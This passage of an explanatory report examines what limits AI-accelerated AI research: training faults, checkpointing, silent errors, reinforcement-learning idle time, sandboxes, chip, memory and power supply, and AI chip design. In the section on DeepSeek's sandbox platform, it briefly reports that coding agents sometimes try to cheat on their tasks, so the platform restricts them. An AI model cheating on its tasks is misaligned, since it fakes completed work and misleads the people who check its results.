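The real limit is usually lower, because a chip also has to move data. Suppose a kernel needs 1 millisecond for arithmetic and 2 milliseconds to fetch its data. Even if it does both at once, it takes at least 2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle at least half the time. Better code helps only if it moves less data, as fusion does. Machine faults and slow networks also take up time that faster kernels can't recover.

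Lower-precision arithmetic can raise the limit itself. Chips can generally do about twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits, and the numbers take up half the memory. A company that still trained with 16-bit numbers might train twice as fast with 8 bits and four times as fast with 4 bits, if the model learned equally well. Perfect code would multiply that by at most 2.5, for a combined speedup of up to 10 times. Many companies have less to gain, since some production models already use 8-bit numbers. Rounding errors can also harm training, and a chip needs special circuits for each format. Nvidia's newest chips have circuits for 4-bit numbers, but software can't add these to older chips.

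The other way to get past the limit is to do less arithmetic. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best known general method had needed 49, so the saving is 2 per cent. New model designs and better training methods have saved far more. Hardware utilisation does not limit such savings, but finding them takes training experiments.

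## Faults, storage and networks in large training runs

Engineers can test most kernels on a single chip, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that have to work in sync. In each training step, groups of chips process different parts of a batch of text and calculate how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results over the network, and none can start the next step until they finish. If one chip fails, the others have to stop too, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint.

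*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest model of 2024 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, mostly in the chips and their memory. Planned maintenance and updates stopped the run another 47 times. Useful training still filled more than 90 per cent of the time, because software handled nearly all the restarts and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

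### How faults grow with the number of chips

If every chip fails at the same constant rate, faults increase in proportion to the number of chips. Llama 3's training run on 16,384 chips stopped every 3.1 hours on average, so at the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

This is only a rough guide, because fault rates differ between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 chips. At that failure rate per chip, Llama 3's run would have stopped every half hour instead of every three hours.

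Fault rates have also improved. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips, compared with 3.8 calculated from the Llama 3 figures. Faulty arithmetic in the chips had been the most common cause, but it fell to fourth place after engineers addressed specific types of failure and removed malfunctioning chips more aggressively. The chips' memory is now the most common cause.

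At the newer rate, 100,000 chips would run for about 50 minutes between faults. But Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for that scale, so faults may increase faster than the number of chips.

| Training run | Chips | Time between unexpected interruptions | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | about 14 hours | up to 97% |
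| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, 2026, restarting all chips | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta, 2026, restarting one group | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% (estimate) |

The drop to 44 per cent comes from slow restarts as well as frequent faults. With about 100,000 chips, a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Setting up the network connections between chips takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, while a normal one takes about 20 seconds.

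Meta addresses this by dividing the chips into groups that each train a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue without it. When the group returns, it copies the current state of the model from a healthy group.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 chips in 12 groups. They calculate that training stops completely for three minutes per fault instead of ten, which raises useful time to 80 per cent. In the test, training stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, so the three-minute figure seems to depend on two later fixes working as planned. Without them, useful time would be about 72 per cent.

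In a smaller test on 256 chips, the finished model showed no significant harm when groups dropped out and returned. Meta lacked the resources to repeat that comparison at full scale.

Software has solved a problem of this size before. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes an earlier run that took about 57 days, although its chips could have done the work in about 25. Useful training therefore also made up about 44 per cent of that run's time, and companies now achieve over 95 per cent on much larger clusters.

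### How often to save

Saving a checkpoint may pause the run, but if developers save too rarely, each fault destroys a lot of work. Let δ (delta) be the length of the pause, M the average time between faults and τ (tau) the time between saves. The pauses take up a share δ/τ of the run. A fault comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys τ/2 of work, so the lost work takes up a share τ/(2M). The sum of the two shares is smallest when

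τ = √(2δM)

and the share of the run lost is then √(2δ/M).

With 30 minutes between faults and a one-minute pause for each save, the best interval between saves is just under 8 minutes, and the run loses about 26 per cent of its time. If the pause lasts only ten seconds, the best interval is about 3 minutes and the loss falls to about 11 per cent. These figures exclude restart time. The loss depends only on the ratio of the pause (δ) to the time between faults (M), so a company that moves to a cluster with six times as many faults has to make each pause one-sixth as long to keep the loss the same.

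Storage speed matters because thousands of chips write their data at once. Llama 3's storage system used 7,500 servers and could accept 2 terabytes a second continuously, or 7 at its peak. Each chip saved up to 4 gigabytes. If every chip saved that much, the total would be about 65 terabytes, which would take 33 seconds to write at the continuous rate or 9 at the peak. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls these bursts of writing a major challenge because they briefly used the storage network's full capacity.

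*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids most of the wait for each save by copying each chip's data into the server's ordinary memory while the chip keeps computing. It sends a backup to another server when the network is idle. For a model with 256 billion parameters, a standard method paused training for 13 seconds per save, and the new one for 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. ByteDance can therefore save after every step and lose less than 1 per cent of its training speed.

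Engineers can thus largely remove the bottleneck of slow storage with better code, as long as the servers have enough spare memory. They still need permanent storage in case the whole system goes down, but they can write to it less often.

### Errors that do not stop the run

Some faulty chips give wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the chips combine their results after every step, one wrong number can spread to the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

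These faults take far longer to find than crashes do. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, and each search took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 of the model's two trillion parameters suddenly jumped by more than ten million. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool detected only about 70 per cent of such faults. Wan and colleagues therefore run the same calculation on several groups of machines and look for the group that produces a wrong result. This works but takes computing time away from training.

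Compilers can cause silent errors too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude give some users worse answers in August and early September of that year. The bugs were in the systems that run the finished models. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

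The third bug was in the compiler for Google's TPUs. To choose the next word of an answer, Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. A workaround for another problem had hidden the bug since December 2024. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

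The bug was hard to trace because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic took about ten days to reverse the change for Claude Haiku 3.5, the only model in which it confirmed the bug. It then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

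All three bugs affected answers to users, and Anthropic reports no effect on training. But developers use similar code in reinforcement learning to generate the answers that a model learns from, so an unnoticed bug there could make the next model worse. To catch such a bug, AI engineers would need more sensitive tests than Anthropic had at the time.

### Splitting one run over more chips

The network limits how much a company can speed up a training run by using more chips. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a message between chips in different racks of the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The links between distant chips also have less capacity. In Llama 3's cluster, the top layer of the network could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the layers below could send it.

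Engineers reduce traffic between buildings by keeping the chips that communicate most in the same server or zone. Only the exchange at the end of each training step has to cross between buildings, and much of it can happen while the chips are still computing.

Network communication that cannot overlap with computing matters more as a company adds chips. Suppose a training step takes 18 seconds of arithmetic and 2 seconds of waiting for the network. With ten times as many chips, the arithmetic takes 1.8 seconds but the wait is still 2 seconds. The step then takes 3.8 seconds instead of 20, which makes the run 5.3 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the run could never be more than 10 times faster, however many chips the company added.

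Companies have kept actual losses much smaller than in this example. When Meta doubled the number of chips for Llama 3 from 8,192 to 16,384, utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent, so the cluster did about 1.9 times as much work. Meta kept the batch the same size, so each group of chips had half as much to do per step. A larger batch would keep the chips busier, but beyond a certain size each extra piece of text improves the model less.

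In the later test on 98,000 chips, each chip performed about 450 trillion operations a second, compared with 400 trillion in Llama 3's run on 16,384. The models were different, which limits the comparison, but the result does show that chips can be used as fully in a much larger cluster.

Eth and Davidson expect developers in a software intelligence explosion to shorten training runs by using more efficient algorithms. If the new algorithms needed fewer steps, they would also need fewer data exchanges, so the network would not limit the speedup much. If each step needed less arithmetic instead, the network would take up a growing share of the training time.

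### Chips that wait during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, some attempts at a task take much longer than others, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the research institute Ai2, the average attempt was 14,628 tokens long and the longest about 32,000. Making every chip wait for the longest attempt in its batch would have wasted up to 54 per cent of the computing.

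*TAILROLL* (2026) measured idle time in several training set-ups. Generating attempts took 50 to 76 per cent of each step, and the chips doing it were idle for 17 to 57 per cent of that time. If the two low figures occurred together, and the two high figures did too, this idle time would make up 9 to 43 per cent of the whole step.

*Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, points out that buying more chips hardly speeds up the longest attempts. A model writes each token after reading the ones before it, so a company cannot finish a long attempt sooner by splitting it among thousands of chips. Developers could stop the slowest attempts early, but *DORA* (2026) warns that these contain some of the most useful information for training.

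Many developers now start new attempts before earlier ones have finished. Reflection AI trained its Beam model this way on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, as it reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, or about four minutes of chip time per attempt.

The disadvantage is that a model may learn from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. According to *Seer* (2025), many practitioners still prefer to wait for every attempt because it makes training more stable. Better scheduling can speed up their training too. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that its system, which also waits for every attempt, made training 2.03 to 2.56 times faster than a widely used alternative.

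Software can therefore give idle chips other work, but it has more trouble speeding up the slowest attempt. One method, speculative decoding, partly shortens the wait by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all at once. Trammell's concern about work that has to happen in order applies here, because an agent that needs hours to finish a task delays the model's learning from that task, however many chips are available.

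### Test environments on ordinary processors

A coding agent also needs somewhere to run its programs, so developers give each attempt a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can edit files and run tests without damaging anything else. Sandboxes run mainly on ordinary processors, not AI chips. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, says that training the model on software tasks required hundreds of sandboxes at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a demand for millions.

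If 10 sandboxes could share one processor core, a million would need 100,000 cores, or roughly a thousand 96-core servers. The real number depends on how much work each agent does, since a sandbox is mostly idle while the model generates its next command. If there are too few processors, expensive AI chips wait for test results. *RollPacker* notes that running code to score attempts can become a bottleneck once generating them gets faster.

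*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform DeepSeek built to run AI agents in sandboxes. The platform packs many sandboxes onto each machine and can resume their work after an interruption. Agents sometimes crash their sandboxes or try to cheat on their tasks, so the platform restricts what they can do and counts a crash as a failed attempt. Better packing lets a company run more agents on the processors it has, but a large enough increase in agents still requires more processors.

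### How much better engineering could recover

The possible gains depend on the type of training. If a run already spends 97 per cent of its time on useful work, perfect fault handling would increase that work by only about 3 per cent. At the 80 per cent that Meta estimates for 100,000 chips, the increase would be 25 per cent. If chips are idle for 43 per cent of a reinforcement learning step, filling all of that time would make them about 1.75 times as productive, a one-time gain equal to five or six months of growth in the world's stock of AI chips.

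AI systems should be able to do much of this engineering, but existing software already automates a lot of it. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, its diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of cases. At ByteDance, removing a machine or retrying resolved more than half of the incidents in 19 large jobs. AI systems could help most with the remaining faults that have no obvious cause, and with speeding up the training code. Wan and colleagues report that code updates during two long runs raised utilisation by factors of 1.25 and 1.58, which was far more than the runs lost to faults.

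The hardware will still wear out, and better software cannot repair a broken chip. Heat also affects training speed, which varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day for Llama 3. When all the chips paused together, the data centre's power consumption could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Meta now uses a system that smooths out these swings, but in the test on 98,000 chips it added 45 seconds to the delay after a failure. Meta says it has since found a way to prevent the extra delay.

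Infrastructure research also needs experimental compute. Nvidia's engineers found software faults in their reinforcement learning system that emerged only as they scaled up to about 1,000 chips. Meta had to wait for 100,000 chips to become available again before it could confirm its fixes. AI systems could write such fixes in minutes but still have to wait weeks to test them.

Meta's engineers avoided part of this wait by simulating a large cluster on ordinary processors. They found that the program that decides which groups of chips are healthy would take 9 seconds with 100,000 chips. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the program took the same time on the real cluster. An AI system could make many such improvements without AI chips, but this method cannot find faults in the code that runs on the chips themselves.

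## Supply of chips, memory and power, and how far AI can speed it up

Better code gets more work out of existing chips, but only factories can supply more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because a chip can take months to get from the seller to a working data centre.

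Sales growth has slowed since the first rush after ChatGPT. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the rate since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total computing power sold to date will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year, because that total is the sum of past sales. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

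The world's stock of chips would keep rising even if sales stopped growing. If it had just tripled in a year, from 1 million chips to 3 million, and factories went on delivering 2 million a year, it would reach 5 million, then 7 million, then 9 million, growing by 67, 40 and 29 per cent. Models of a software-only feedback loop assume a fixed stock of chips, which is very different from flat sales. A company that triples its experimental compute also triples the maximum speed of its research, unless its experiments have to get larger as its models do.

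Most of the growth in AI computing power comes from making more chips rather than better ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the total would grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and more chips a factor of 1.65. Epoch AI's figures are similar. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and the computing power each dollar buys has grown by about 30 per cent a year.

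Spending can't keep growing by 70 per cent a year for long. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 per cent of the American economy. Five more years of such growth would take it to $14 trillion, or over 40 per cent of today's American economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations within months. Money may therefore run short before any component does, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

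### Which parts of a chip run short

A finished AI chip has three main components. Logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data, and advanced packaging connects the two with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The shares are for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips.

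| Component | When it is needed, before the chip ships | Share of world supply used in 2025 | When it was or will be scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | about 16 weeks | about 12% | probably in the next few years |
| Advanced packaging | about 8 weeks | over 90% | late 2024 to early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | at least 8 weeks | over 90% | from 2025, probably through 2027 |

All three memory manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, which suggests a shortage. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the machines. The four designers' share of over 90 per cent is weaker evidence, because it leaves little for anyone else but does not prove that the four wanted more.

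The packaging shortage ended fairly quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly five times as many. But waiting times for AI chips did not fall, because memory had become scarce, according to techsoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. The article is an advisory firm's research note, and such firms earn money by predicting shortages for clients, but Epoch AI's data support it on this point.

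The memory shortage will take longer to fix. New chips need more memory: Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. To increase supply, memory makers need new buildings as well as new machines. IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026), a company blog post based on the manufacturers' own announcements, reports that SK Hynix's major projects will not produce in volume until 2028 or later. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but it has a commercial interest in saying so, because customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices. Nvidia approved three memory suppliers for its next chips in June 2026, but SK Hynix is still expected to provide 60 to 70 per cent.

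The shortage has spread to other parts of the data centre. Memory makers are moving production from ordinary memory to HBM, which leaves less ordinary memory for the servers that hold checkpoints and run agents' sandboxes. In the newsletter *Agentic AI*, Ken Huang cites reports that flash storage is scarce too, and predicts no broad relief before late 2027 or 2028. That is one writer's forecast, but companies are already budgeting for higher prices. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft plans to spend $190 billion in its 2026 financial year, including about $25 billion to cover higher component prices. About 13 per cent of the budget therefore buys no additional equipment, though Microsoft has a reason to blame suppliers when it explains its spending to investors.

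Logic chips have been easier to get because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes similar slack at the start of the AI boom, when factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. The four designers have a 12 per cent share of advanced logic, so existing factories could supply them with at most about eight times as much. If their chip supply grew 1.65-fold a year, the rate in AI 2027, they would reach that limit in about four years. The practical limit is lower because data centres also need networking chips and ordinary processors, many of which come from the same production lines.

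### Electricity

AI's demand for power has also grown quickly. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the AI chips sold so far would draw over 10 gigawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. By July, AI computing was using tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use. OpenAI's data centres alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

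More efficient chips offset only part of this growth. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing capacity grew about fourfold, so computing per watt rose by about a third a year. If the total computing power of each year's new chips grows 2.5-fold and efficiency keeps improving at that pace, those chips will still need nearly twice as much electricity as the previous year's.

Power plants and grid connections take much longer to build than chips take to make. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that American power projects completed in 2023 typically took about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. A data centre can avoid some of that wait by burning gas on site, as xAI did at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but it then needs turbines and a permit to run them. AI may do little to speed up permits, since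 officials and neighbours have to agree.

So far, electricity has not stopped companies from building larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, the record-setting projects are the best funded, and they may have taken the sites with the easiest access to power.

### Paying more or doing without

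A leading AI company that cannot get enough chips at the going price can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The share was probably under half even with the AI laboratories at Google and Meta included. The other chips ran things like recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models, so the leading companies had many users to outbid.

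In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal gave Anthropic a large amount of computing power without anyone having to make more chips.

The strain on supply shows in the price of computing power. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that renting it had become about 30 per cent cheaper each year as chips improved, but that the price rose by about 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Even if it had to pay 30 per cent more for everything, it would still get about 2.4 times as much computing. The same price rise would do more harm to a university group with a fixed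 budget, which would lose nearly a quarter of its computing and might have to end a project it could only just afford.

Money does not help a company that is barred from buying the chips, which is part of DeepSeek's problem under American export controls. It also helps less once the leading companies use most of the world's supply. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies have 20 per cent of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow hardly any faster than the output of the chip factories. Epoch AI expects growth to slow then but not to hit a "wall", since chips will still improve and companies can keep training new models on the chips they have.

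Prices could rise much further. Todd thinks the rent for an H100, which can run about ten copies of a model like GPT-5, might go from about $2 an hour to about $50 if AI agents could do a professional's job. Experiments would then be expensive even for a company that owned its chips, because it could instead earn that money by renting them out or selling the agents' work.

### Three feedback loops with different delays

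Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates AI self-improvement into three feedback loops. The software loop has the shortest delay because it needs no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the technology, but the benefits take months to arrive because factories must first make the new chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots help to build more factories, machines and power plants. This loop has the longest delay because a chip factory takes years to build.

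More computing power can run more AI workers, so each loop can also speed up the others. 80,000 Hours illustrates the production loop with an industry that doubles its output of AI chips roughly every year. If the chips could run 270 million AI workers in one year, they could run about 540 million the next. But extra AI workers help to build factories only if they can do or direct physical work. A new factory also needs equipment from a few specialised suppliers. The most important is ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. ASML and the companies that make its parts would also have to expand.

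AI could raise output sooner by improving existing factories. Some chips on every wafer have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. If AI helped engineers raise a factory's yield from 70 to 84 per cent, it would produce 20 per cent more working chips from the same number of wafers. Yield cannot exceed 100 per cent, so these gains eventually run out, as gains in hardware utilisation do.

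Software can also relieve a memory shortage. When memory is the limit, halving the amount a model needs for each user lets the same chips serve about twice as many users. DeepSeek's MLA reduced memory use per user in this way. Such changes can take effect years before a new memory factory opens, so HBM is a less rigid limit than it would be if only new factories could relieve a shortage.

### AI that designs chips

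Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to use AI in chip design. It decides where to put a chip's large memory blocks, a task called macro placement. Their placement affects the length of the wires, and therefore the chip's speed and power use. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that their system produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts, who can take months. Google says it has used the system for several generations of TPUs.

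Other chip designers disputed the claim. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not published and tested it against alternatives. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that improves a layout through random changes, often gave better results. Igor Markov of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, argued that the 2021 paper lacked important details and fair comparisons.

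AlphaChip's creators replied that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system trains on earlier chips, and had given it far less computing power than Google did. Skipping this step could well make a learning system look worse than it is. But outsiders can't settle the question with Google's own chips, because the designs are secret. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works, though not that it works better than the alternatives.

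Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate all of chip design so that AI can design the chips used to train the next AI. The company raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. The funding reflects investors' hopes and doesn't settle whether AlphaChip's method was as good as its creators say.

Even a large improvement in placement would save only part of the design time. If a chip takes 24 months from first plans to mass production, using AI to cut two months of placement work would shorten the project by about 8 per cent. Fully automating design could save much more, but factories would still have to make and test the chips. AlphaEvolve's small improvement to a TPU circuit had to go through the same process.

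### From a better design to a trained model

Suppose an AI system produces and checks a complete new chip design today. The table gives a favourable timeline for the remaining steps. The manufacturing and installation times come from Epoch AI, while the four weeks of testing and the three-month training run are assumptions.

| Step | Time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Make and test the first sample chips | 20 weeks | mainly the testing |
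| Manufacture the chip in volume | 16 weeks | very little |
| Install the chips in a data centre | 2–13 weeks | planning and fault-finding |
| Train the first model on them | 13 weeks | the length of the run, with better algorithms |
| **Total** | **51–62 weeks** | |

Installation has become much faster. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to put new hardware to work, and later that year it needed only weeks. Manufacturing is harder to speed up, because each wafer has to go through many steps in order. If the sample chips had a serious fault, making a second round of samples would add another 20 weeks.

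Each full pass through the chip technology loop would therefore take at least about a year, even if an AI designed chips instantly. In that year, algorithmic efficiency would roughly triple at Cunningham and colleagues' rate, even without the new chip.

A better design would spread quickly once production had started. When the stock of chips triples in a year, two-thirds of all chips are less than a year old, so a new design can soon make up most of the world's computing power. But the effect on total growth is modest. AI 2027 projects that chips will improve 1.35-fold a year and their number will grow 1.65-fold, so total computing power will grow about 2.2-fold. If AI doubled the rate at which chips improve, they would improve about 1.8-fold a year, and total computing power would grow about 3-fold.

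### What Moore's law cost

For decades, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite the figure as evidence that research has diminishing returns.

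The same figure also supports the opposite conclusion. The estimate covers about 43 years, enough for 21 doublings of transistor numbers, while research effort doubled only about four times. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, that gives a return to research of about 5, compared with the 1 they use for AI software. If chip research still had a return of 5 and AI could do all of it, the chip technology loop would accelerate strongly even though each step gets harder.

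Progress may be slower than the historical average implies. That average includes decades when transistors were far from their physical limits, and the next doubling may be much harder. Chip researchers also need test wafers and expensive equipment, so multiplying only the number of researchers could help much less than the historical return suggests. Even if the feedback loop is very strong, each round will still take about a year because of the time factories need.

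### Are chips near the end of their improvement?

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for methods that let large models run on fewer chips, thinks that hardware progress is nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025, he argues that people who expect superintelligence forget that computing is a physical process. A chip has to bring data to the circuits that use it, and the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than memory, so a designer could easily build a chip that is extremely fast in theory but spends most of its time waiting for data.

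Dettmers writes that graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects the remaining gains, from connecting chips better within racks and data centres, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

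This matters to him because he believes steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply those resources at roughly constant cost. Without them, companies have to pay exponentially more, and he predicted that scaling would last one or perhaps two more years. He does not expect a superintelligence to change this, because he thinks it could do little to speed up memory development and manufacturing, and that the transformer is already close to the physical optimum.

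Dan Fu, who leads kernel work at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that the industry greatly underuses its current chips, and that designing software and hardware together could make them about ten times as productive. According to another summary, Plushcap's *Research POV*, he says leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of a chip's theoretical performance. Together AI sells computing power and the software to use it well, so it benefits if customers accept his argument.

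Perfect code could make a run at that level five times faster. Llama 3's training run used its chips about twice as efficiently, so some companies have less to gain. Fu gives a good reason to expect several more years' worth of improvement, but these gains are also one-time, which fits Dettmers's picture of the field fairly well.

Recent data are harder to reconcile with the claim that chips no longer improve. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. This conflicts with the peak Dettmers places in 2018, though the two may measure different things, since he excludes one-off features. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because of hardware with better memory and faster links between chips. Dettmers could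 answer that these are the last one-off gains he predicted, and the next few years should show whether he is right.

His claim about resources does not fit the history of chips. Engineers multiplied the number of transistors on a chip more than a millionfold with 18 times the research effort, so both effort and progress grew exponentially, but progress grew much faster. He may still be right about the future, when physical limits are closer. AI progress did not slow in the months after his essay. Todd found in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model was on trend on one index and well ahead of trend on another, although he thought an unusually large training run might explain the lead.

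Even if Dettmers is right that chips have stopped improving, companies can still build more of them. Using AI 2027's figures, growth in computing power would fall from about 2.2-fold to 1.65-fold a year, and each doubling would take about 17 months instead of 10. AI companies would notice within a year or two, mostly in the cost of chips and electricity, because each increase in computing power would require more of both.

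## What limits AI-assisted research inside the leading companies today

Most of an AI company's research compute never goes into a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest presumably went to trial runs, failed runs and unreleased models. So when researchers or their agents wait for chips, those chips are probably running other experiments more often than training the next big model.

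The estimate is another reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's assumption that companies used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the other 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, 27 times Whitfill and Wu's ratio. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Whitfill and Wu's training figure could include runs that Epoch AI does not count as final.

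If the final training run uses 10 per cent of a company's research compute, better algorithms that halve the compute it needs would free only 5 per cent of the total. Faster kernels can save more, because experiments use them too.

AI agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which would take almost nothing away from experiments, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would leave them about half of the chips and so halve the maximum speed of research. In either case, the increase suggests that OpenAI considered running more agents a better use of those chips than running more experiments.

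### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside study of research at a single AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

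METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The data include models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models were available, was about 1.7. Three finished runs in about four months suggest that long training runs did not delay the next model much, although a company with enough chips can let its runs overlap.

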